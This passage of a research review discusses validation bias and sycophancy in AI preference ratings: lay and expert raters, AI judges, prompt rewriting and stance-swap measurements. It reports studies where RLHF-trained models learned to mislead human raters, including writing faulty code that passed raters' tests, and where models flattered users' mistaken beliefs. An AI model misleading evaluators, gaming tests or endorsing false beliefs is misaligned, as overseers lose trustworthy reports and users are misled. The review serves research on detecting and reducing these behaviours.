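3. If they treat it equally well, choose the one that does more for the asker's goal. If they are still equal, choose the one whose tone suits the asker better.

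| Claim | The answer agrees | The answer disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| True | Give credit. Do not look for criticism that isn't needed. | Mark it down, however polite it is. |
| False | Mark it down, even if it is kind and otherwise useful. | Give credit if the correction is accurate and the answer still helps. |
| Unknown | Mark it down if it presents the claim as settled. | Mark it down if it presents the claim as refuted. |

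When the truth is unknown, the best answer explains what is uncertain and what would help settle it. Raters should accept what askers say about their feelings, but not necessarily their explanation for those feelings.

In the running example, the asker wants exercises to wake up the ninety percent of their brain that they believe is idle. The answer depends on that claim, so the rater looks it up and marks it false before reading any answer they might like and want to defend. The answer that recommends puzzles to unlock the rest of the brain loses credit, although the puzzles are harmless. The rater gives credit to the answer that corrects the claim and recommends sleep and spaced practice, which still help with memory. If two answers correct the myth, the rater chooses the one with more useful advice, and counts a sneering tone against an answer only if the advice is equally good.

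Now suppose the asker writes, correctly, that people use practically all of their brains and asks how to remember names. The rater should mark down an answer that objects that not every region is equally busy at every moment, because the objection doesn't correct any error.

A third asker reports feeling sharper after a week of brain exercises and credits the exercises. The rater has no reason to doubt the feeling, but better sleep, practice at that particular puzzle or the expectation of improvement could also explain it. Congratulating the asker on unlocking their brain goes too far, and so does telling them they imagined the change. A better answer might suggest comparing how well they remember a new list of names with and without the exercises.

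The asker who needs a training routine for a film character isn't making the claim, so a rater who knows the purpose goes straight to step 3.

The order of the steps puts accuracy above charm, so a dull correction always rates higher than a charming falsehood. This seems right for a question about a medication dose but may be too strict for a party game. Limiting step 1 to claims that a good answer depends on removes the most trivial cases. Developers could relax the rule further when little is at stake, but they would then rely on raters to judge the stakes as well as the truth.

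## Expert and lay raters

Rewarding accurate corrections only works if raters can tell which answer is accurate. Anyone can look up the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains, but a rater comparing two answers about a drug interaction may not understand the sources they find. They still have to choose, so they fall back on what they can judge, such as fluency, confidence and tone. A persuasive answer that agrees with the asker's mistake can do well on all of these.

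A simple formula shows where expertise should matter most. Suppose the asker's claim is false, and a rater knows this with probability k. Raters who know it still pick the agreeing answer with probability c, out of courtesy. Raters who don't know it pick the agreeing answer with probability s, which is higher if the answer is persuasive or the misconception is popular. Then

P(agreeing answer wins) = kc + (1 − k)s

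and replacing lay raters with experts lowers this probability by

(k for experts − k for lay raters) × (s − c)

As an invented example, suppose the agreeing answer wins with 10% of raters who recognize a misconception (c) and 70% of those who miss it (s). If 90% of lay raters recognize the misconception, the agreeing answer wins only 16% of the time, and experts can hardly improve on that. If only 30% recognize it, the agreeing answer wins 52% of the time, and experts with a 90% recognition rate would reduce that to 16%. If the agreeing answer were clumsier and s were 40%, experts would reduce its win rate by 18 percentage points instead of 36. They would make no difference if courtesy led informed raters to pick the agreeing answer as often as uninformed ones do. In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, crowdworkers made more mistakes on harder misconceptions, which is consistent with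 this model.

### Confident answers and hurried raters

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of confidence directly. They gave chat models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously on tasks such as summarizing news and explaining how to do something. Crowdworkers then checked the answers for errors and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The figures below exclude refusals.

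| Hidden instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained the most errors, but crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. Even if every reported error was real, crowdworkers caught only about one in eleven of the faulty authoritative answers, compared with more than half of the faulty cautious ones. The researchers were not specialists in all these subjects, so their advantage probably came more from care than from knowledge. They concede that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased.

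Crowdworkers' general impression of an answer also affected how true it seemed to them. They rated answers as less factual when the answers belonged to a different question, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Similarly, a rater who likes an answer because it is kind to the asker may be slower to suspect that it is false.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when models train on rewards that imitate such judgments. The study gave 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage. Ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. The models had only about 7 billion parameters and are now far out of date.

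Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people accepted their wrong answers more often. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, the share rose by 18.3 percentage points. After training with the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong on 58.5% of the reading questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two options.

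The students were misled even though they knew how to program. In a pilot study, they had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write faulty programs that also passed the students' tests. Expert raters therefore need enough time to use their expertise. The Chatbot Arena result also suggests that first-party labels can harm people other than the asker, because a reward model trained on askers' votes made wrong answers more convincing to outsiders.

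### Noticing when an answer takes the asker's side

Those two studies measured whether raters noticed errors, and their prompts did not include a mistaken belief held by the asker. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to validation bias by comparing how well experts and laypeople recognize agreement. The researchers had GPT-5.6 reply in its default style, as a close friend and as a therapist to Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. They distinguished between soothing the person, offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing the person's account of what happened or who was to blame.

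Ninety-four U.S. adults each read one post and its three replies and looked for these behaviors. Two experts from a university counseling program labeled 60 of the same replies. By majority vote, the lay raters noticed 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked, or 60%, compared with 86% of the instances of soothing. They also correctly recognized 86% of the cases without endorsement. Ordinary preference raters would probably notice less endorsement, since nobody asks them to look for it.

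The lay raters also found the three styles about equally helpful, giving the friend style 2.87 out of 4, the therapist style 2.78 and the default 2.73. Yet in the full set of almost 9,000 replies, those in the friend style endorsed users' interpretations of events 13 percentage points more often than those in the therapist style. Ratings from outsiders like these would give a model little incentive either to endorse the asker's account or to stop endorsing it.

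The gap between experts and laypeople is less clear than the 60% suggests. With only 30 instances, the true share could be from 42% to 75%. The two experts agreed only modestly with each other about endorsement (weighted kappa of 0.40), and the average lay rating matched the average expert rating about as well (0.41). Neither group judged whether the endorsement was warranted, and some of the people who posted had surely been treated badly.

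In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the same 90 chatbot answers to medical questions from a Reddit forum. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the three chatbots, while the laypeople rated all three favorably. However, the physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, and the laypeople rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and how easily they could act on the advice. The laypeople might have noticed some of the same problems if asked about them.

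Evidence from law is less complete. *Objection Overruled!* (2024) reports that laypeople were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than from lawyers when they didn't know the source. Lawyers tend to hedge and give both sides, so their advice may have earned less trust than a confident answer would. But the laypeople weren't necessarily wrong, since the model's advice could have been good. *JudgmentBench* (2026) contains 1,530 pairwise choices from 51 lawyers, but none from laypeople to compare them with.

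### Misconceptions that raters share

Outside raters are least useful when they hold the same false belief as the asker. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) studied such a case in Bangalore, where doctors often prescribe drugs that clinical guidelines advise against. A hundred people read pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhea and a tension headache. Both chatbots made the same correct diagnosis, but one recommended the treatment in the guidelines and the other what local patients usually get, such as antibiotics for the cold.

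Fifty-four participants preferred the local treatment in at least two of the three comparisons, which was not a statistically significant preference either way. But 64% of participants with a university degree preferred the chatbot that followed the guidelines, compared with 28% of those who had not gone beyond grade 12. Only two participants explained their choice by saying that antibiotics are inappropriate for viral infections.

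The patients in these conversations had not asked for antibiotics, so the raters had no stated belief to defer to out of politeness. The result looks like self-agreement. If an asker insisted on antibiotics, many of these raters would be inclined to agree without any wish to flatter.

Physicians can have the same bias despite their training, for professional reasons. Raghunath and colleagues cite a survey in which up to 88% of doctors reported prescribing antibiotics for viral infections, and research suggesting that doctors prescribe partly to meet what they think patients expect. Prescribing for that reason resembles courtesy toward the asker. A developer who wants answers to follow clinical guidelines should therefore ask medical raters to check the guidelines rather than rely on their usual practice.

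### Specialists in training and testing

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues required annotators to have a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge multilingual prompts. These three categories make up 54% of the dataset. After the researchers filtered out outlying ratings, agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.894 for science and 0.897 for code, almost the same as the 0.896 for general prompts. Agreement therefore does not show what the specialists added, and no lay group rated the same items.

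In HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote the criteria for judging answers, and graders decide whether an answer meets each one. Every criterion has a positive or negative point value, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). For example, a physician could award points for telling a patient that antibiotics won't cure their cold, and a grader without medical knowledge could check whether the answer did so. A newer version, HealthBench Professional, applies the same approach to 525 conversations with clinicians, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

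Expert criteria seem to help. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of criteria-based grading, cites a benchmark in which judges were about 27% more accurate with expert criteria than with model-written ones. In *ClinAlign* (2026), a model scored 51.0 on HealthBench after training with criteria that physicians had revised, compared with 46.9 for automatic drafts. But training with criteria generated from a set of general health principles produced a score of 51.1, so physicians may not need to revise every list. None of these results measures sycophancy.

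A list of criteria also covers only what its writer thought of. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted errors into answers to HealthBench questions and had three models grade the altered and original versions. For each model, the most common result was a tie. If the physician who wrote the criteria did not foresee that an answer might endorse the patient's mistaken theory, an answer that does may lose no points for it.

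OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the project most closely related to validation bias. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal responses, rated models' answers or advised on policy. One aim was to stop ChatGPT from affirming ungrounded beliefs linked to mental distress. In a published example, a user says that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and the model takes the fear seriously while stating plainly that no aircraft can do this.

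Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. Compared with GPT-4o, the updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired responses on mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania, 42% fewer on emotional reliance and 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide. OpenAI had changed the model in many other ways, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the clinicians' work. Without lay ratings of the same responses, it is also unclear how many of the failures only a clinician would have caught.

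### How far experts agree

| Experts | What they judged | Agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 specialists in science and code (Wang and colleagues) | Which answer is better | Weighted kappa about 0.90, after filtering |
| HealthBench physicians | Whether an answer meets a criterion | All gave the same verdict in 77.5% of cases |
| Clinicians reviewing sensitive conversations (OpenAI) | Whether a response is desirable | 71–77% |
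| Counseling annotators (Chi and colleagues) | How much a reply soothes the person | Weighted kappa 0.80 |
| The same annotators | How much a reply endorses the person's account | Weighted kappa 0.40 |

The agreement percentages overstate how well raters agree because some agreement happens by chance. HealthBench physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Most cases had two graders, so 77.5% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.36.

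*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians for causes of disagreement. Differences in how strict individual physicians were explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Having the right specialty made no detectable difference, but the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty and could have missed an effect. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Since the physicians did not ask the questions themselves, a note from the asker might help them more than further training would, though missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation.

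Other studies find that agreement depends heavily on the material. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two independent groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions each. Their agreement was low on about 6% of cases for some models' answers and on more than 28% for others. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), agreement between experts classifying short sets of texts fell from 93% on clear ones to 60% on those on which language models had disagreed. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three communication experts on the research team rated the same conversations. They mostly agreed, but the team concluded from their remaining differences that nobody should treat expert labels as the ground truth.

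Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify HealthBench's criteria, and the models labeled about 70% of them normative, meaning that they concern what a good response ought to do. A physician knows more than the asker about the right dose, but has no special authority over how much detail the asker wants or whether a small benefit is worth an unpleasant treatment. Afolabi and colleagues reported that laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. A model trained only on experts' preferences could therefore learn to write answers that suit experts but are harder for laypeople to understand.

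Experts are also expensive. HealthBench needed 262 physicians, and even the students in Wen and colleagues' study could earn $9 for one correct and confident verdict on a program. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers 30 pence to score a pair of answers and 60 pence to check the pair for errors. A developer can save money by sending experts only the comparisons that depend on a difficult factual claim. Looking for disagreement among lay raters will miss some of these comparisons, because raters who share a misconception can agree on the wrong answer.

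### Help for lay raters

The simplest way to help raters is to give them more time. The correct answers to the reading questions that Wen and colleagues used came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Ordinary readers could therefore find the answers, although the researchers did not measure how much each extra minute helps. Letting raters look things up is not enough by itself, since Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were allowed to and still missed most of the faulty answers.

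Raters seem to take errors into account more when they are asked about them first. Hosking and colleagues compared people who gave only an overall score with people who first went through a checklist of errors. The second group's scores were more closely related to almost every kind of error. This supports having raters assess the asker's claim before they choose an answer, though a checklist can't help someone who fails to spot the error.

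Explaining the correction produced the largest measured gain. Raghunath and colleagues repeated their experiment with another hundred people, adding a short explanation to the advice that followed the guidelines. For the cold, the explanation was that antibiotics treat bacterial infections. In this group, 85% preferred the chatbot that gave this advice, compared with 46% in the first group. The share rose among both more and less educated participants.

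The other chatbot gave no explanation, so some of the gain may have come from giving any reason at all. One participant said the explanation showed that the chatbot was educated. A false answer can also include reasons, such as the story about NASA's camera filters. The result is better evidence that corrections should include explanations than that explanations help raters find the truth.

Labels showing an answer's sources or the model's confidence have a similar weakness. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), these two kinds of label scored highest on perceived accuracy and trust before participants learned which answers were correct, although the differences were small. Correctness barely affected trust, with an effect size of 0.084. If ratings are roughly normally distributed, a random correct answer would earn more trust than a random incorrect one only about 52% of the time. A label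 that makes every answer look more reliable doesn't help raters unless it also widens this gap in trust between correct and incorrect answers.

An AI-written critique could point out an error the rater would miss. Sharma and colleagues suggest giving raters assistance as a remedy for sycophancy but did not test it. However, raters may defer to the critique. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reconsidered cases where their answer differed from an AI judge's, after seeing the judge's reasons. Those near the edge of their expertise switched to the judge's answer significantly more often than those who knew the topic deeply. Lay raters know even less, so they may accept a mistaken critique as readily as a sound one. A developer could measure this by planting false critiques and checking how often raters follow them.

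## AI judges as outside raters

An AI judge did not write the prompt and has no stake in the question, so every label it produces is a third-party label. But the judge still reads the asker's opinion in the prompt, and it may have learned from human preferences that people like to hear their opinions confirmed. Developers can also accidentally tilt a judge toward agreement, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed with rubrics that stressed values such as supportiveness. UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated, was one of the three sources in which preferred advice, taken together, was more validating than rejected advice.

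Most experiments on how models react to a user's opinion measure the replies the models write, and far fewer measure which of two replies a model prefers. A model that flatters its own user might still choose well between two answers written for somebody else, so results on replies are only indirect evidence about AI judges.

### Ratings that follow the asker's opinion

The clearest direct evidence comes from reward models. *One Bias After Another* tested five, and they often stopped preferring a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one, even though the rest of the prompt was the same.

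The researchers also tried to remove this habit from the reward models by finding the direction in the models' internal representations that separates agreement from disagreement and deleting it. This cut an 8-billion-parameter model's rate of switching from 36.5% to 16.0% on one set of questions, but raised another model's rate from 75.6% to 88.7% on a set of math problems.

General-purpose chat models can also serve as judges. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 judges that write out their verdicts and 7 reward models on pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference. For 295 of the pairs, a language model rewrote the worse response to agree with or flatter the user and removed such language from the better one. After these edits, the share of a judge's correct choices that became wrong ranged from 8.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 50.3% for Auto-J, an older model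 built for judging. For the reward models, the share was between 10.5% and 20.5%.

All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier. Some of the changes are noise. Across all twelve biases in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. Zhou and colleagues varied the flattery in the responses but not the asker's opinion, so their test can't show whether a judge sides with whatever the asker believes.

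An AI judge may be misled even when it can check the facts. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge inspected a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly. It still failed the work after reading a false note from a supposed expert, scoring it 0.70 instead of 0.99. An asker's confident claim could have a similar effect, though the note in this example did not come from an asker.

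### A constitution that discourages sycophancy

One remedy is to tell the judge not to reward flattery. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B the full text of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. Each model then ranked sets of candidate replies by how well they followed it.

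To see what the rankings rewarded, the researchers turned the constitution into a rubric of 329 behaviors and used 89 of them, mostly ones that varied enough in their data to be informative. Each reply got a score φ on every behavior, and the researchers fitted a weight β for each one:

reward = β₁φ₁ + β₂φ₂ + … + β₈₉φ₈₉

The fitting method extends the Bradley-Terry formula from pairs to longer rankings. A positive weight means the judge tended to rank replies higher when they showed that behavior, with the other 88 scores held equal. For example, if the weight for sycophancy were 0.2, a reply that scores 3 for sycophancy would gain 0.6 points, which would multiply its odds of beating an otherwise equal reply by about 1.8.

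It is rarely possible to tell from a single reply whether it is sycophantic, because praise for a good poem may be deserved. Gaebler and colleagues therefore had a model rewrite the prompt without the user's opinion and collected a fresh reply. If a user says they love a poem and the original reply rates it 5 out of 5, but the fresh reply rates it 3, the original gets a positive sycophancy score because it moved toward what the user wants to hear. A reply that moves the other way scores on a separate item, called performative independence.

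The weight on sycophancy was positive with Gemma as the judge, even though Gemma was given the constitution. With the same instructions, the weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. A developer would therefore have to measure a judge's rankings to know whether it favors or penalizes sycophancy. All three judges saw the original prompts, including the user's opinion.

A general preference for generous feedback probably doesn't explain Gemma's result. The feedback task paired each text once with a user who liked it and once with a user who disliked it, so high ratings pleased the user in only half the cases. The weight is still a rough measure of the judge's bias, because the researchers fitted it to rankings from four tasks at once, including political questions and job recommendations, and because each model both scored the rubric items and ranked the replies.

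The next step was to train each model on the replies that scored highest under its reward. The researchers then measured the trained model's framing gap:

framing gap = average rating when the user likes the text − average rating when the user dislikes it

The text is identical in both cases, so a model that judged only the text would have a gap of about zero. Subtracting a penalty for sycophancy from the reward narrowed the gap substantially in all three models, even for arguments, although training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. The penalty also covered performative independence, so a model could not increase its reward by contradicting the user for its own sake.

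The framing gap is measured on replies. It narrowed even for GPT-OSS, whose rankings had already penalized sycophancy. A wide gap in a trained model therefore doesn't prove that its judge rewarded flattery, because the model may have flattered people before that training.

As a broader safeguard, the researchers refitted the reward so that desirable behaviors could not have negative weights and undesirable ones could not have positive weights. If the rankings favor sycophancy, this constrained fit will usually set its weight to zero, which removes the direct reward for sycophancy without penalizing it. Sycophancy can still gain from other behaviors that tend to accompany it. Adding the penalty to this version also narrowed the framing gap but did not close it.

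Both remedies correct the reward without changing the judge. They work only for behaviors that the rubric includes and the grader can score accurately. A developer who trains an ordinary reward model directly on Gemma's rankings would have no separate weight to correct.

### The same conduct, described by a stranger or by the user

In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared models' verdicts on a person's conduct with their replies to that person. They used 200 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one condition, they asked seven models to comment on the actions of an unnamed narrator, using five wordings and taking the majority verdict. In the other, they sent the same posts as user messages with no further instruction. GPT-4.1 then labeled whether each reply implied that the person had acted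 wrongly.

When the person was the user, the models withheld between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of their critical verdicts. They rarely turned favorable verdicts into critical ones. GPT-5, for example, did so with only 3.5% of its favorable verdicts, but withheld 40.6% of its critical ones.

Some of this difference may arise because only the first condition asked for an evaluation. A model that got only the post might have offered sympathy because nobody had requested a verdict, rather than to spare the user. A cleaner comparison would ask for an evaluation in both conditions.

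An AI judge falls somewhere between the experiment's two conditions. The asker is a third party to the judge, like the unnamed narrator, but the judge has to decide which reply would serve the asker better. It could judge that the asker behaved badly and still give a higher rating to the reply that leaves this out. The experiment didn't test that choice, but it suggests that models can often give a critical verdict, which a developer could collect separately.

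An AI judge's verdict depends on the model, so it is not a gold standard. On the same posts, Claude found the narrator at fault 94% of the time and Qwen 58%. On another forum, for unpopular opinions, the models also moved from disagreement toward partial agreement or no stance when the opinion was the user's.

### Changing "I" to "they"

Rewriting a prompt in the third person keeps the story but removes the user from it. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues tested how this affects models' replies. The first four rows of the table give how many percentage points more often models showed a behavior than people did, before and after the rewriting. The last row gives how often a model told both parties to the same conflict that they were not in the wrong.

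| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, general advice | 56 → 45 | 59 → 45 | 56 → 30 |
| Validation, posters whom the forum blamed | 76 → 32 | 58 → 34 | 51 → 34 |
| Accepting the premise, general advice | 34 → 23 | 30 → 30 | 30 → 30 |
| Accepting the premise, posters whom the forum blamed | 34 → 41 | 35 → 44 | 40 → 44 |
| Siding with both parties | 40 → 35 | 68 → 64 | 67 → 68 |

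Validation fell everywhere, but the models accepted the premises of blamed posters more often than before. Cheng and colleagues also describe a rise in siding with both parties, though it barely changed for these three models.

The results are probably mixed partly because the rewriting changes who holds a belief but leaves the belief in place. The rewritten request "A person wants exercises to wake up the idle ninety percent of their brain" contains the same false premise as the original. A third-person account of a quarrel can also read like a neutral report, even though it still contains only one side's version.

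Which third person the opinion is attributed to also matters. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 14 models on 42,000 factual questions and found that the models followed an opinion most readily when the user presented it as shared with the model, as in "we think", and least when the user attributed it to another AI. Citing an outside source was among the stronger influences, so a rewriter that turned "I think" into "experts think" could increase sycophancy.

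### Turning statements into questions

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tried removing the assertion from the prompt. They began with 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta. They turned each question into ten matching statements that varied in certainty, in whose view they expressed and in whether they affirmed or denied the point. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all the questions and statements, and two AI graders scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

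Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Scores rose further when the user expressed a belief or a conviction. Part of the gap may come from the measure itself, since a neutral question contains no opinion for a reply to endorse.

The researchers then tested ways to reduce sycophancy when the user makes a statement. The figures below are estimates from their statistical model, and lower figures mean less sycophancy.

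| What happens to the user's statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.13 |
| The model gets an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The same model rewrites it as a question, then answers | 0.16 |
| A separate model rewrites it, and the answering model gets only the question | −0.55 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to judges. A model that both rephrases the user's opinion and answers has already read that opinion when it answers. Hiding the opinion from the answering model worked better. In a related experiment, changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped less than the plain instruction did.

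Other work on model replies also casts doubt on asking a model to disregard what it has read. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can't simulate how they would decide without a piece of information. They do better when they can send a censored version of the prompt to a fresh copy of themselves, though they sometimes knowingly override the copy's answer in the user's favor. *SWAY* (2026) instead has the model consider both the user's assumption and its opposite before answering. This brought sycophancy close to zero in most of the models tested, including some that a direct instruction had not helped.

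The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary recommends the rewriting to developers but notes that the prompts were artificial single messages on topics without a correct answer. The ten percent myth does have a correct answer. In the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same replies much higher sycophancy scores than GPT-5 did. The gap between these two graders was almost as large as the gap between the most and least sycophantic models they graded.

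### Hiding the stance from the judge

Together, these experiments suggest that a separate model should rewrite the prompt before the judge sees it. The reward model results give this some direct support, because those models had chosen the right answers before the user's suggestion appeared. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of whether training on a blinded judge's preferences produces a less sycophantic chat model.

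The rewriter should turn the asker's claims into open questions instead of deleting them. Suppose the asker writes, "I know we only use ten percent of our brains, so give me exercises to wake up the rest." If the rewriter leaves only "Which exercises improve memory?", an answer that corrects the myth will look like a digression, and the judge may mark it down. A better version is "Do people use only ten percent of their brains, and what improves memory?"

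Emotional cues need to be neutralized as well as opinions. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) found that pleas for reassurance and signs of distress often made nine open models more sycophantic. In the study by Li and colleagues, the share of critical verdicts that models withheld rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points when a note said the user had been feeling lonely.

Gaebler and colleagues used such a rewriter to measure sycophancy, and the instructions they gave it would also suit a judge. The rewriter had to keep every fact the answer depends on, copy any poem or code exactly, and never replace the user's opinion with its opposite.

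Even a good rewriter can't always hide what the asker believes, because the answers may reveal it. An answer that begins "You're right that most of the brain sits idle" shows the judge the asker's view. A developer could edit such openings, but the judge would then be comparing answers that the chat model never wrote.

Hiding the stance also discards information that the judge sometimes needs. A second asker might correctly write that the ten percent figure is a myth and ask for help with memory. After rewriting, both askers' prompts could look the same, so the judge would score an answer the same for both. But a paragraph debunking the myth would help the first asker and waste the second one's time. A blinded judge also can't tell whether an answer needlessly disputes something the asker got right or adopts a claim the asker never made.

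In other cases, the asker's stance defines the task. Someone who has decided to leave a job and wants a resignation letter doesn't need a balanced discussion of whether to resign. Someone preparing for a debate may want the best arguments for a view they have just stated. And if an asker correctly suggests an answer that a judge would have missed, hiding the suggestion removes a useful hint.

Judging the claim separately from the reply avoids many of these losses. One model receives only the claim, phrased as a question, and labels it true, false or uncertain. A second model receives the full prompt, both answers and that verdict, and rates how well each answer handles the claim and serves the asker. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built already rates the validity of each claim as well as the reply. Giving the first model only the claim would separate the two judgments more strictly.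 For a quarrel, the first model could assess an unnamed person's conduct, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues. The verdict would be "uncertain" when different models disagree.

This design would let the judge prefer a correction for the first asker, who is wrong about the brain, and plain memory advice for the second, who is right. But the second model still sees the asker's opinion and could defer to it despite the first model's verdict, much as the database judge deferred to a false note after checking the rows. A developer could limit this by making the verdict binding, so that an answer endorsing a false claim can't beat one that corrects it, however well it suits the asker otherwise. Any mistake by the first model would then carry over into the labels.

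## Measuring and correcting validation bias in a dataset

A developer can measure validation bias in human or AI raters by changing what the asker believes and keeping everything else the same. Ordinary preference data can't isolate this bias because each pair of answers comes with only one stance from the asker. If the answer that agrees with the asker wins, the rater may have preferred it because it agreed or because it was better.

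### Swapping the asker's stance

A stance-swap test has four steps.

1. Choose a claim with a known answer, or a dispute with two defensible sides.
2. Write two prompts that ask the same question and differ only in what the asker believes. One might be "Do people use only ten percent of their brains? I think they do," and the other the same question followed by "I don't think they do."
3. Write one answer for each side, worded to fit both prompts. An opening such as "You're right" would fit only one of them.
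4. Show both answers, in random order, to one group of raters with the first prompt and to another group with the second. Count how often each answer wins.

The estimate is a difference between two probabilities:

V = P(an answer wins when the asker shares its stance) − P(the same answer wins when the asker holds the opposite stance)

Suppose 45 of 100 raters prefer an answer that endorses a myth over one that corrects it when the asker believes the myth, and 25 of another 100 do when the asker rejects it. The validation bias, V, is 0.45 − 0.25, or 20 percentage points. With 100 raters per prompt, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so a developer would average V over many claims.

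A developer needs both V and the correction's win rate when the asker is mistaken, because V alone does not predict what a model will learn. In this example, the correction wins most comparisons even when the asker believes the myth, so a reward model that fits the data would still score the correction higher. If every rater believed the myth and ignored the asker, V would be zero, but the reward model would learn to give higher scores to answers that endorse the myth.

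*SWAY* measures a similar swap as the logarithm of a ratio. This method needs no judge or correct answer, but its score is harder to interpret. In the example above, the score would be 0.26 if it counted wins for the myth but 0.13 if it counted wins for the correction. The score also becomes extreme when one probability is close to zero. In one test, models chose the better of two machine-written answers while a user leaned toward or away from the first. Claude Opus 4.6 was the least affected, with an average score of 0.25, which corresponds to choosing the first answer about 1.8 times as often when the user favored it. Mistral Large 3 reached 5.97 with one wording, which is possible only if it never chose the first answer when the user leaned away from it.

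A third, neutral prompt would show whether raters reward agreement or punish contradiction. If the answer endorsing the myth won 30% of the time with a neutral asker, the believer's stance would have added 15 percentage points and the doubter's would have removed 5. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) uses a neutral baseline for models' replies to everyday advice questions. It records the stance a model consistently takes when asked neutrally, then has the user state the opposite preference without any new argument, and counts a switch as sycophancy.

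Testing only one stance can make a stable preference look like sycophancy. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed 90% of the time with users who said that books are better than movies. It disagreed about as often with users who said the reverse, so it had a stable preference for books. On other questions, such as cats or dogs and tea or coffee, it agreed with both sides.

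### Disputes without a right answer

The both-sides test in *ELEPHANT* offers a template for measuring validation bias in personal conflicts. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side. In one post, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had said the daughter knew nothing. In the retelling, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say that. Eleven models gave a one-word verdict on each version, and on average they cleared both people in 48% of the conflicts.

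To apply this to raters, a developer would write one answer siding with each person. The answers would say "the mother" and "the daughter" instead of "you", so that they could stay the same whoever asked. If one rater judges each telling, V becomes

V = share of disputes decided for the asker both times − share decided against the asker both times

The score in *ELEPHANT* is only the first of these shares. Subtracting the second removes the part that chance would produce, because raters who chose at random would side with the asker both times in 25% of disputes and against the asker both times in another 25%. Suppose that in 100 disputes, raters favor the asker both times in 40, the asker's opponent both times in 15, and the same person regardless of who asks in 45. V is then 25 points (40 − 15), while the *ELEPHANT* score is 40%.

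Retelling a story from another person's point of view can also change its facts. GPT-4o might give the mother excuses that the daughter's account leaves out, and a rater who changes sides may be responding to those excuses. A stricter test would use the same neutral account in both prompts and change only the last line, which says who is asking.

### Belief and courtesy

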